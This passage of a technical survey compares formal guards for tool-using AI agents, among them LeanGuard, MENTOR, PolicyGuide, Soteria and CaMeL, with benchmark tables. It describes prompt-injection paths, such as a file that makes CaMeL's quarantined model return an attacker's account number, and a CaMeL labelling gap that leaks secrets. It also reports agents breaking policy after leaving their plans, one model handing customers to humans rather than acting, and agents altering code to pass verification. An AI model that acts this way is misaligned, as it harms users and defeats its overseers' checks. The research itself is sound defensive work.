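| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

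The tool repaired 88 of the 252 calls with a wrong argument (35%), typically in 2 milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 redirected a refund to the original payment method, which corrects the mistake in the tablet example. Another 18 charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. The tool repaired none of the 38 denied flight bookings.

The search ran after the conversations had ended, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later found the same correction itself, and it completed 16 of those tasks. It completed only 7 of the other 66. This suggests the repairs were useful, but agents may have found the correction more often on easier tasks.

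The customer may not want a repaired call, even if it is proven to comply with the policy. For example, a customer who agreed to a Mastercard refund might prefer to keep the tablet if the money can only go to a gift card.

### When no permitted step exists

Feedback can't help an agent that lacks permission to do its job. Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard with feedback against prompt injection, on the DTap benchmark. The agents were allowed to read data but not change it. The success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for attacks that addressed the agent directly, and from 22.3% to 3.8% for attacks hidden in data. But the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

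The permissions caused most of this drop in completed tasks. In the telecom domain, where legitimate tasks rarely change data, agents completed about 75% of tasks with or without LeanGuard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% with it. Allowing legitimate changes would presumably let agents complete many of the lost tasks in other domains, but it could also let some attacks through. In the attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no calls that changed data. The harm was in the agent's written answer, which LeanGuard does not check.

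### Finding a next step with a game

LeanGuard's feedback identifies an unmet rule but leaves the agent to plan the rest of the task. MENTOR (Anand et al., October 2026) also works out which calls would bring the agent closer to finishing.

Their main example is a company's travel manual. An employee wants to fly from Toronto to Chicago in business class and gives no urgent reason. A language model translates the manual into linear temporal logic once, before any task starts. For a given route, the formulas are:

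| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Check the distance before booking anything. | ¬(*train* ∨ *flight*) **W** *checked* |
| Never book a flight on a route under 500 km. | **G**(*short* → **G** ¬*flight*) |
| Complete a booking before finishing. | **F**(*train_ok* ∨ *flight_ok*) |

**G** means "always" and **F** means "eventually". The formula *a* **W** *b* means that *a* must hold until *b* happens, or for the whole task if *b* never happens. Each route has its own copy of the formulas, so checking the distance to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. The booking rule is a duty that stays open until a booking tool confirms success.

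MENTOR turns the formulas into a game between the agent, which chooses calls, and the environment, which chooses their results. Each position represents what the rules still require. An algorithm marks a call as unsafe if the call breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if it helps fulfil a duty not yet met. All other calls are allowed but bring the agent no closer to finishing.

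| Position | Unsafe | Progressing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance unknown | Either booking; finishing | Checking the distance |
| Under 500 km | Booking a flight; finishing | Booking a train |
| 500 km or more | Finishing | Either booking |
| Booking confirmed | None | Finishing |

A further rule allows business class only if the employee has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. This rule concerns an argument, so MENTOR checks it with the SMT solver Z3. If the check fails, the solver looks for a permitted value. The task then unfolds as follows:

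1. The agent tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call and suggests checking the distance.
2. The agent ignores the suggestion and tries to book a flight. MENTOR blocks this too.
3. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 km.
4. It tries to book a business-class flight. The game permits a flight now, but the solver rejects business class, and MENTOR suggests the same call with economy class.
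5. The agent books an economy flight. The tool confirms the booking, so the agent may finish.

Requests and some tool results are free text, so a second language model converts them into structured facts, such as "no urgent reason". If that model makes a mistake, MENTOR applies the rules to the wrong facts.

The game also lets MENTOR partly address missing calls. Agent-C can end a session with an error if a required call is missing, whereas MENTOR refuses to let the agent finish and reminds it of the unmet duty. MENTOR still can't make the agent act or the airline confirm a booking. In the MANTRA tests, it let agents finish after 25 calls even with unmet duties, so it enforced the safety rules more strictly than the duties.

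### Advice as text or as probabilities

MENTOR can add its advice to the tool's output as text, which works with any model. With access to token probabilities, it can also change them while the model writes a call. Let *p*(*t*) be the model's probability for token *t*. The new weight is

$$\tilde p(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \text{ leads only to unsafe calls,} \\ p(t) + \eta\, b_t & \text{if } t \text{ continues a progressing call,} \\ p(t) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

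and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. The tests used η = 0.5. The counter *b<sub>t</sub>* starts at 1 and rises at each step in which the agent doesn't make the progressing call.

Suppose the distance is unknown and the model gives 70% to `book`, 10% to `check` and 20% to the names of other permitted tools. Both booking tools are unsafe, so `book` drops to zero. The weight of `check` rises to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, which is 75% after rescaling. If the agent calls another tool instead of `check`, the counter rises to 2. With the same starting probabilities, `check` would then get 85%.

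The finished call still needs a check after masking, because masking treats each argument separately, and two arguments that are acceptable alone may form a forbidden combination.

Anand and colleagues tested both methods on four domains of their MANTRA benchmark. Each cell in the table gives pass^5 (success in all five attempts) without MENTOR, with text advice, and with changed probabilities. The two commercial models could receive only the text advice.

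| Model | Operations | *Sneaky Sasquatch* | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6%, 21%, 38% | 21%, 9%, 42% | 5%, 18%, 30% | 20%, 36%, 57% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45%, 64%, 55% | 33%, 77%, 37% | 11%, 26%, 40% | 36%, 57%, 61% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 51%, 77%, 57% | 23%, 79%, 65% | 16%, 25%, 25% | 34%, 66%, 50% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 60%, 70%, 66% | 53%, 65%, 58% | 21%, 39%, 18% | 52%, 64%, 55% |
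| GPT-5.4 mini | 62%, 77% | 49%, 63% | 21%, 40% | 34%, 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64%, 72% | 58%, 72% | 23%, 26% | 55%, 64% |

Text helped in every case except Llama on *Sneaky Sasquatch*. Some of the gains are uncertain because the baselines vary between runs. In another set of runs, Qwen3.6 passed 39% of the retail tasks without MENTOR, and text would show no gain over that baseline.

Changing the probabilities worked better than text advice for Llama, the weakest model, in all four domains. In one *Sneaky Sasquatch* task, the agent must check the inventory before giving a patient food. Llama tried to hand over milk without checking. With text advice, it repeated the blocked call and never treated the patient. When MENTOR masked the call for giving food, Llama checked the inventory, found cheese and gave it to the patient.

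Stronger models could usually act on the text, and most did better with it than with changed probabilities. Changing the probabilities also led to more calls. On airline tasks, Llama proposed an average of 28 calls with changed probabilities and 6 with text. Even Llama did better with text on AgentOrca's bank tasks, where its pass^5 rose from 0% to 76% with text and to 43% with changed probabilities.

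The next table compares MENTOR with other guards on the same four MANTRA domains. It gives the share of single attempts that succeeded, averaged over the domains.

| Guard | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 47% | 46% | 62% |
| DynaGuard | 30% | 37% | 34% | 45% |
| Progent | 31% | 47% | 48% | 59% |
| AgentSpec | 33% | 56% | 48% | 65% |
| MENTOR, text | 55% | 72% | 66% | 68% |
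| MENTOR, probabilities | 57% | 66% | 63% | 65% |

AgentSpec is the most informative comparison because its rules and MENTOR's came from the same translation process. In a separate test of pass^5, MENTOR with text beat AgentSpec in 14 of 16 combinations of model and domain. Guidance probably explains much of the difference. On a task like the business-class booking, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden class in 13 of 20 runs but suggested no alternative, and in 5 of those runs the agent never booked a flight.

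### Guidance before a call is blocked

LeanGuard and MENTOR act on the agent's tool calls, but some procedures consist mostly of conversation. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer which phone setting to change, and verify the result. If it skips the diagnosis and gives the wrong instruction, there may be no forbidden call to block.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns the policy into a graph of steps, each with a condition for completing it. Whenever the customer sends a message, a language model reads the conversation and follows the graph from the last saved position. It stops at the first incomplete step and tells the agent what to do next. Facts count only if a tool result confirms them, so a customer can't complete an eligibility check by claiming to be eligible.

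The PolicyGuide experiments used GPT-5.4 as both the agent and the verifier. The table shows pass^4. PolicyGuard, an earlier system by the same researchers, gives advice only when the agent proposes a call that would change data.

| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

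The large gain in telecom fits the explanation that checks on calls come too late for procedures of this kind. The retail gain could be due to chance. Kang and colleagues also tested the parts separately on a subset of 40 telecom tasks. Pass^4 was 25% without help, 33% when the agent had the graph in its own prompt, 35% when the verifier had the written policy but no graph, and 68% with both the verifier and the graph.

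PolicyGuide does not enforce hard constraints. A language model judges whether each step is complete, and the system blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so the call goes through if the agent immediately repeats it. The verifier costs about $0.40 per conversation. For rules that can be formalised, Kang and colleagues suggest adding a deterministic monitor, which would also block the repeated call.

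## Can a whole plan be checked before any tool is called?

A monitor decides on one call at a time, so an agent may change something before it finds that it can't finish the task. If the agent writes out its whole plan first, a verifier can reject a plan that would get stuck halfway or that leaves out a required later step, such as closing a case the plan opens. Soteria (He and colleagues, November 2026) checks plans this way before any tool runs.

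### Plans as states and guarded transitions

Some earlier work verified simpler plans. *VeriPlan* (2025) describes a tool that translates people's rules into temporal logic, lets them adjust how flexible each rule is, and runs a model checker on a language model's everyday plans. These plans are fixed lists of steps, and the tool doesn't enforce the rules during execution. An airline agent needs a plan with branches, because whether it may cancel a reservation depends on what the lookup returns.

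In Soteria, a language model writes the plan as a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes, called states, are stages of a procedure. Each edge, called a transition, makes at most one tool call. The plan may take a transition only if its guard, a condition on the data collected so far, is true. The plan ends in an accepting state if the task is complete, or in a halting state if the agent can't safely continue.

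The plan that omits the check for flown flights has six states. The variable `rid` is the reservation ID, `resv` is the reservation, and `hrs` is the number of hours since booking.

| State | What the plan does there | What the verifier knows on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| `LOOKUP` | Looks up the reservation | `rid` is a valid ID |
| `CHECK_AGE` | Calculates `hrs` | Also, `resv` is what the lookup tool promises to return |
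| `CHECK_RULES` | Goes to `DO_CANCEL` if `hrs` ≤ 24, and otherwise to `NOT_PERMITTED` | Also, `hrs` is the time since booking |
| `DO_CANCEL` | Cancels the reservation | Also, `hrs` ≤ 24 |
| `DONE` (accepting) | Ends | Also, the cancellation tool has returned what it promises |
| `NOT_PERMITTED` (halting) | Ends | The facts known at `CHECK_RULES`, and `hrs` > 24 |

The last column gives the symbolic state, Σ(*s*), a formula for every combination of values the variables could have when the plan reaches state *s*. The proof therefore covers all reservations at once. The verifier starts from the plan's precondition, and at each transition it adds the guard and the postcondition of the tool the plan calls. If several transitions lead to the same state, it joins their formulas with "or".

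Soteria turns three checks into verification conditions and passes them to Dafny:

- **Tool preconditions.** If the plan calls tool *a* with arguments *v* under guard *g*, then $\Sigma(s) \wedge g \Rightarrow P_a(v)$, where $P_a$ is the tool's precondition.
- **Progress.** Some values must satisfy Σ(*s*) at every state before the end, since otherwise the plan contains a branch that can never run. At a state with guards $g_1, \dots, g_n$, at least one guard must always hold: $\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow g_1 \vee \dots \vee g_n$.
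- **Policy compliance.** Every path to a final state must produce a trace that satisfies the policy.

The cancellation plan passes the progress check because `hrs` ≤ 24 and `hrs` > 24 cover every case. If the model had written `hrs` < 24 and `hrs` > 24, the plan would get stuck for a customer who booked exactly 24 hours ago, and Dafny would reject it.

### Finding the missing flight check

The plan's variables don't record which tools it has called, so the verifier adds ghost state, which exists only in the proof. This state contains a step counter, a log of the calls to each tool that the policy mentions, and, for each variable, a list of the tools whose results contributed to it.

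The policy requires that before every cancellation, the agent calls a tool named `No-Flown` for the same reservation and gets the answer "true". Let *C* be the log of cancellations and *F* the log of calls to `No-Flown`. At both final states, Dafny must prove

$$\forall c \in C\ \ \exists f \in F:\ f.\text{step} < c.\text{step}\ \wedge\ f.\text{rid} = c.\text{rid}\ \wedge\ f.\text{result} = \text{true}.$$

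Both logs start empty and stay empty through the lookup at step 0 and the calculation of `hrs` at step 1, because this rule mentions neither tool. At `NOT_PERMITTED`, *C* is still empty, so the formula holds. The cancellation at step 2 adds a record to *C*, so at `DONE` the formula requires a matching record in *F*. *F* has none, so the proof fails. Soteria rejects the plan and tells the model which rule failed.

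Repairing the plan requires both a call to `No-Flown` and a guard that allows the cancellation only after the call returns true. Without the guard, the plan would cancel even when the log recorded a false result, and the formula would fail.

The list of contributing tools is for checking rules about data, such as a rule that a refund amount must come from the reservation. If the model writes a fixed amount into the plan, the list for the refund variable is empty and the check fails. But the list shows only that the amount depends on the reservation lookup. A refund of twice the fare would pass, so a limit on the amount needs its own rule.

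A plan can't contain loops, although a single step can process every item in a list. A plan can leave a judgement to a language model, such as choosing among flights, if the plan states a condition the answer must meet. The verifier assumes this condition holds, and Soteria checks the actual answer at run time and halts if several attempts fail.

### Reusable sub-plans

A request to cancel a reservation and refund the customer involves two standard procedures. Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for such procedures, each with a precondition and a postcondition. The main plan calls a sub-plan as if it were a tool, and the verifier uses only those two conditions, without going through the sub-plan's states again.

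Sub-plans made planning much more reliable for GPT-5.4 mini on the airline tasks and shrank the median plan from 11 states to 8. With them, 65 of 68 planning rounds ended with a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without. The remaining failures were mostly syntax errors, which are easier to fix than a plan that breaks the policy.

### Why a monitor is still needed

The agent may depart from its plan. If the planner uses up its eight retries without producing a plan that passes every check, Soteria continues with the one that came closest and warns the agent about the unproved rules.

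A runtime monitor therefore checks every proposed call against the tools' preconditions and the policy. It doesn't need a solver because it evaluates the rules on the actual trace. When it blocks a call, it returns the reason and a flowchart of the remaining steps to the agent. Branches are removed from the flowchart as results rule them out. For example, the cancellation branch is removed once a result shows that the customer booked 26 hours ago.

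The agent can still make calls outside the plan if they break no rule. For example, if the customer also asks about a second reservation, the agent can look it up. Soteria has a stricter mode that runs only fully verified plans and blocks every other call, including this harmless lookup.

Both modes depend on accurate descriptions of the tools. If a tool's result breaks its postcondition, Soteria aborts the task, because the proof relied on that postcondition.

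*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's workflow in Lean, with a precondition and a postcondition for each step. It makes the much stronger assumption that the language model achieves the postcondition whenever the precondition holds. Lean then proves that the steps fit together. In one workflow, it found a step that needed evidence from an earlier step but had no access to that step's text. The proof doesn't constrain what the agent does, so the system inspects the trace after a run to find the step that failed.

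Five models solved an average of 58.3% of 50 hard software issues with workflows that passed the check and 43.5% with workflows that failed it. However, Wang and colleagues compared only three workflows of each kind, and those that passed may have been better designed in other ways.

### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from τ²-bench's airline and retail domains and from Toolathlon. Conformance was 100% for all four models on all three benchmarks, while no baseline exceeded 93%. The baselines were an unguarded agent, AgentSpec, a language model that judges each call (NeMo Guardrails), and a monitor called Agent Behavioral Contracts.

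Conforming success is more informative because the results were graded using the monitor's own rules. Each table cell shows conforming success for the unguarded agent, the best baseline and Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34%, 50%, 60% | 20%, 20%, 35% | 2%, 2%, 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28%, 36%, 62% | 34%, 39%, 46% | 2%, 2%, 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30%, 30%, 70% | 32%, 32%, 56% | 5%, 5%, 9% |
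| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52%, 56%, 88% | 46%, 46%, 90% | 12%, 12%, 19% |

In eight of the twelve cells, none of the other guards beat the unguarded agent. Claude Opus 4.6 gained most in retail. Without a guard, it often transferred customers to a human instead of making a change, and Soteria's plan specified which change to make and when.

The advantage for smaller models is less certain. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 mini attempted the airline tasks five times with three planning retries instead of eight. Its conforming success averaged 50.8% with Soteria and 48.0% with AgentSpec, a difference that could be due to chance. Soteria's conformance was still 100% in every run, while AgentSpec's averaged 91.2%.

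Every model completed few of the 43 Toolathlon tasks, and two completed fewer with Soteria than without a guard. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 13 to 8, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 7 to 4. But the number of tasks completed without breaking a rule rose from 5 to 8 for Opus and from 2 to 4 for Haiku. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the rules matter, since some only require careful practice.

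Soteria costs more in conversations because it makes a new plan after each message from the customer. An airline task with GPT-5.4 mini cost 12.5 cents, up from 3.1 cents without a guard. With Gemini 3 Flash, the cost rose from 2.0 to 13.4 cents. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and Soteria reduced the cost of these tasks for every model. For Opus, the cost fell from 97 to 43 cents. Agents also did less on these tasks with Soteria. Gemini made 62 calls to write files, compared with 281 without a guard.

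### Which part of Soteria did the work

An ablation on the airline tasks added one part at a time. Each cell gives conformance and then conforming success.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 64%, 34% | 58%, 28% |
| Unverified plan | 74%, 44% | 54%, 32% |
| With verification | 80%, 46% | 56%, 32% |
| With sub-plans | 80%, 50% | 58%, 38% |
| With the runtime monitor | 100%, 60% | 100%, 62% |

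Adding the monitor made conformance perfect and gave Gemini its largest gain in success. Gemini's raw utility stayed at 62%, so it completed no more tasks than before, but it no longer broke any rules in completing them. GPT-5.4 mini's raw utility rose from 54% to 60%.

Verification alone added one successful task for GPT-5.4 mini and none for Gemini. Nearly all of GPT-5.4 mini's plans passed verification in the full system, yet without the monitor the model broke a rule in a fifth of the tasks. Most of these violations probably happened because the agent departed from its plan.

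The ablation didn't test the monitor without a plan. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, which blocks calls but offers no plan. Its conforming success rate was 50% with GPT-5.4 mini and 36% with Gemini. The plan therefore probably helps agents recover after a blocked call, much as MENTOR's suggestions do.

### CaMeL: a program written before the agent reads anything

The model that carries out a Soteria plan reads the results of tool calls, which may contain an attacker's instructions. The monitor would block forbidden calls, but an attacker might still cause harm through permitted ones. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), prevents outside text from changing the plan at all. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

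1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It sees no outside data.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. The privileged model never sees the results.
3. If the program needs a fact from a text, it calls a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it, and it tracks these labels as the program computes new values.
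5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. The program reads the file, gets the account number and amount from the quarantined model, and sends the money. An instruction hidden in the file can't add a call that changes the user's password, because the program is already fixed. But it could make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number. A policy that requires the recipient to come from a trusted source would block this payment, but it would also block payment of a genuine bill.

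Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how much CaMeL's policy checks reduce task completion. They ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo. With the checks off, it completed 66.7% of the tasks with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% with either model.

Separating the two models had already stopped almost every attack. Without the policy checks, 1 of 240 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 and 4 of 382 against MiMo-v2.5. With the checks, none did. These results may understate the value of the checks, because AgentDojo's attacks are weak by current standards. *APPA* (2026), which describes another defence based on data flow, omits the benchmark because frontier models resist its attacks without any defence.

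Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. If a program assigns to a variable inside a branch that depends on a secret, CaMeL's interpreter labels the variable secret only when the program takes that branch. When the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its old value and stays public, so it can reveal the secret. They built their own interpreter in Lean and proved that untrusted or secret data can't influence protected outputs this way, apart from what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

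### Checking data flow in advance

CaMeL has the whole program before the first tool call, but it checks each call against its policies only when the program reaches that call. CaMeLoT also checks the program in advance. It converts the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker to search for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model receives the path and revises the program.

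This makes it possible to require later steps, such as resolving or escalating every incident ticket that the agent opens. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty versions of a plan for a computer-security team. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but gives little evidence of how often such faults occur.

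CaMeLoT accepts programs with loops, which Soteria rejects, but it ignores the conditions on loops and branches and treats every path as possible. It therefore could not prove that a plan cancels only recent bookings. It also can't check facts that are unknown until the program runs, such as who can read a shared file. It reproduced 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo's tools and left the rest to CaMeL's own checks.

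Python is hard to analyse in advance, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends a purpose-built language for plans. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses one that makes every dependency explicit. Its verifier follows labels through the whole plan and rejects the plan if untrusted data could reach a tool that requires trusted input.

On AgentDojo, this check reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0% and the success rate of attacks from 0.4% to zero. The verifier rejected about 53% of runs before any tool call, usually because the plan passed a tool's output to an action that required trusted data. SPA ends the request after a rejection. Girrens and Wang chose this so that an unsafe plan can't be revised repeatedly until it passes, but it also prevents the model from correcting an unintentional error, which Soteria allows.

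### Reducing the cost

Many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on outside data, so a useful agent needs a way to make exceptions. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that can "endorse" a value, or declare it trusted. The model decides which values to endorse when it writes the program, before it reads any outside data. It first tests the program on simulated data, so it can fix errors without exposure to an attacker's text.

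With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, about as many as CaMeL without policy checks. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Once the program has endorsed the file, a data-flow rule can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one. Without endorsement, Randori blocked this attack, but utility fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5.

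Asking the user is another way to make exceptions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparisons exaggerate how much enforcement hurts an agent's performance. In these comparisons, a guarded agent fails a task when the policy blocks a call that an unguarded agent can make freely. But a person would often have to approve consequential calls by either agent in practice. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure how many tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals.

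The agent Prudentia has access to the policies and the labels on its data when it plans. It can also ask the user to endorse a source once. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. On AgentDojo, Prudentia improved task completion without approvals by up to 9% over FIDES, an earlier agent with data-flow rules, and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

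Guidance after a blocked action helps here too. Without its suggested remedies, *APPA* completed fewer tasks, and attacks succeeded no more often. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extended CaMeL to agents that delegate work to one another. The loss of utility tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that developers can recover only part of the utility lost under data-flow rules by changing the number of agents, their tools and the connections between them. Balancing direct communication against isolation helped. The study proposes controlled exceptions to the rules as the next step.

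## How do we know the formal specification says what was meant?

A verifier checks a program against a specification, and a runtime monitor checks a tool call against one, but neither can detect that the specification differs from what the developer wanted. People usually notice when a specification is too strict because legitimate work fails, whereas one that is too weak lets the wrong behaviour pass every check.

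### A sorting method that returns nothing

Dafny accepts this method:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires that no element of the result be larger than a later one. An empty result has no pairs of elements to compare, so it satisfies the condition whatever the input. The specification lacks a second postcondition, `multiset(r) == multiset(a)`, which requires the result to contain each value exactly as often as the input does.

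Some plausible alternatives to that line are still too weak. The table shows which outputs four specifications accept for the input [3, 1, 3].

| Output | Ordered | Ordered, same length | Ordered, same set of values | Ordered, same multiset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 3] (correct) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| [0, 0, 0] | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
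| [1, 3] | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| [1, 1, 3] | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

A precondition can be wrong too. With `requires |a| == 0`, the method above meets even the complete postcondition, because the only valid input is the empty list. *VerusEval* (2026), a framework for evaluating specifications that language models write for Rust programs, points out that a specification still passes verification if it omits a constraint, excludes valid inputs or requires nothing.

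### What "verified" can mean

Vempaty and colleagues argue that a single verification rate hides three separate questions:

| Question | How they measured it | What the measurement misses |
|---|---|---|
| Did the verifier accept the program? | They ran Dafny. | Missing or meaningless postconditions |
| Does the proof refer to the specification? | They checked whether any `ensures` clause names a predicate or function from the specification file. | Predicates that are themselves too weak |
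| Does the specification match the requirement? | They ran verified programs on hidden tests, and ran postconditions on correct and incorrect outputs. | Requirements that no test covers |

Dafny can accept a program without checking it against its specification. In a reproduction of an earlier method for generating Python programs by way of Dafny, using Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs for HumanEval. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, 3.4% had one that did not refer to the specification file, and 1.9% had one that did. On two other sets of Python problems, 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to the file.

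Much of this is probably due to the prompt, whose example had no postcondition, only a main method with `expect` statements about particular inputs. Dafny assumes these statements during verification and checks them only when the program runs. It therefore proved that the code was well formed and would terminate, but in most cases it proved nothing general about the answers. Still, 92.6% of the programs passed HumanEval's tests.

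The check for a reference to the specification takes less than 10 milliseconds, but it is crude. It would reject a method that doubles a number and has the postcondition `r == 2 * x`, even though that postcondition is complete, and it would accept a reference to a predicate that is always true. The 94.7% of programs with no postcondition are therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the 98.1% that failed the check.

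Vempaty and colleagues also built VCG, a system that enforces this check on every component. The hidden-test failures described earlier come from VCG. A weak specification could have caused them, but so could errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests.

Testing the postcondition directly gives clearer evidence. The VeriContest benchmark includes Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into a runnable function and tests it on correct and incorrect outputs. Of the 1,316 VCG programs that passed both verification and the hidden tests on VeriContest problems, only 535 (41%) also had specifications that passed the benchmark's checks on preconditions and postconditions. A correct program with a weak specification does no immediate harm, but the verifier may accept a later change that breaks the program.

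### Testing the specification itself

A useful specification has to reject wrong programs as well as accept correct ones. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of an assertion that a list's length is at least zero, which holds whether the program is correct or faulty. Many of the model-written assertions tested in the study either failed on correct programs or were too weak to reject buggy variants.

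The result depends on which wrong outputs the developer chooses. Suppose the developer tests the sorting specifications on the input [3, 1, 2], with [ ] and [0, 0, 0] as the wrong outputs. The specification that compares sets of values rejects both, so it looks correct. To expose its flaw, the developer needs a wrong output that adds or drops a duplicate.

A solver can find some bad specifications without any examples. It can search for an output that violates the postcondition, and if none exists for any valid input, the postcondition requires nothing. It can also check that at least one input satisfies the precondition. *VerusEval* includes a test for trivial specifications of this kind that needs no reference answer. But the faulty sorting specification would pass this test, because it rejects unsorted lists.

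If a trusted reference specification exists, a model can try to prove that the generated specification is equivalent to it, as the CLEVER benchmark requires. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that failures on CLEVER are hard to diagnose, because the specification, the code or the proof could be the cause. Outside benchmarks, developers rarely have a reference specification, because if they had one, they would not need a model to write it.

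Showing the model the code also creates a risk that the specification will repeat the code's mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for incorrect programs. Far more of these specifications failed verification on the incorrect program, as they should, than passed. Still, only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was both syntactically correct and consistent with the requirement. The study calls a specification that passed "weak" if it merely required too little and "misled" if it followed the program's mistake. Misled specifications made up more than half of those that passed for each of the three models, and 82% for GPT-5.5. Writing the specification from the requirement alone, before any code exists, would remove this source of error.

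**Banning unproved assumptions.** Besides `assume`, Dafny has the attributes `{:axiom}`, which makes the verifier accept a statement without proof, and `{:verify false}`, which turns off verification for part of a program. A script can search for all of these. In Lean, a script can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and Sankar and colleagues reject any theorem about their monitor that depends on `sorry` or a nonstandard axiom. Such bans guarantee a real proof, but it may still be a proof of the wrong statement, as with the empty sorting method, which contains no assumptions.

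**Comparing with the original program.** When a model annotates or rewrites existing code, the old program is a second source of evidence about what the developer wanted. If the task is only to add annotations, a script can remove them and check that the remaining code is unchanged. This catches an agent that alters a program to pass verification. If the code may change, a developer can run both versions on the same inputs, as Ma, Mikek and colleagues did with the formal models in SWE-Proof. Comparing a sorting program that always returns an empty list with any working one would expose the error on the first non-empty input. But requiring the outputs to match would also preserve the original's bugs, and a new function has no original to compare with.

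### How a model translates a policy

A company's policy gives even less to test a specification against, because it is written for people and seldom includes examples of right and wrong conduct. Autoformalisation means translating such natural-language rules into a formal specification, usually with a language model. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) say in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that recent models have made this practical by reducing the manual work that had limited formal methods.

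MENTOR, the system that guides agents with a game, translates each manual once, in a loop with three roles for a language model:

1. The translator reads the manual and the list of tools, and writes formulas about the order of calls and conditions on their arguments.
2. The evaluator reads the manual and writes test traces. It labels each one as compliant or not.
3. An ordinary program applies the formulas to the traces and lists every disagreement with the labels.
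4. The translator revises the formulas, or contests a label by pointing to the manual. The evaluator reviews these objections.
5. The orchestrator, which coordinates the process, settles the remaining disagreements by referring to the manual.

The loop ends when the formulas and labels agree or when it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the agent must check the distance of a route before booking it, but the translator fails to apply this rule to each route separately. The evaluator writes a trace, labeled non-compliant, in which the agent checks the distance from Toronto to Chicago and then books a trip from Toronto to Montreal. The faulty formula accepts this trace, so the program reports that the formula and the label disagree. If the evaluator never thinks to include a second route, the error goes undetected.

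Anand and colleagues say that agreement is evidence of a good translation but does not prove that the formulas capture every requirement. They used Claude Opus 5 for the loop, so the translator and evaluator could share a misreading. To test how much the model matters, they had other models write the formulas and measured how often the guided agents succeeded. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent passed in all three attempts.

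| Domain and agent | Rules by Claude Opus 5 | Rules by GPT-5.5 | Rules by Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 47% | 9% |
| Operations, Qwen3 8B | 64% | 68% | 34% |
| Operations, Gemma 4 E4B | 75% | 79% | 68% |
| Retail, Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 9% | 25% |
| Retail, Qwen3 8B | 39% | 39% | 46% |
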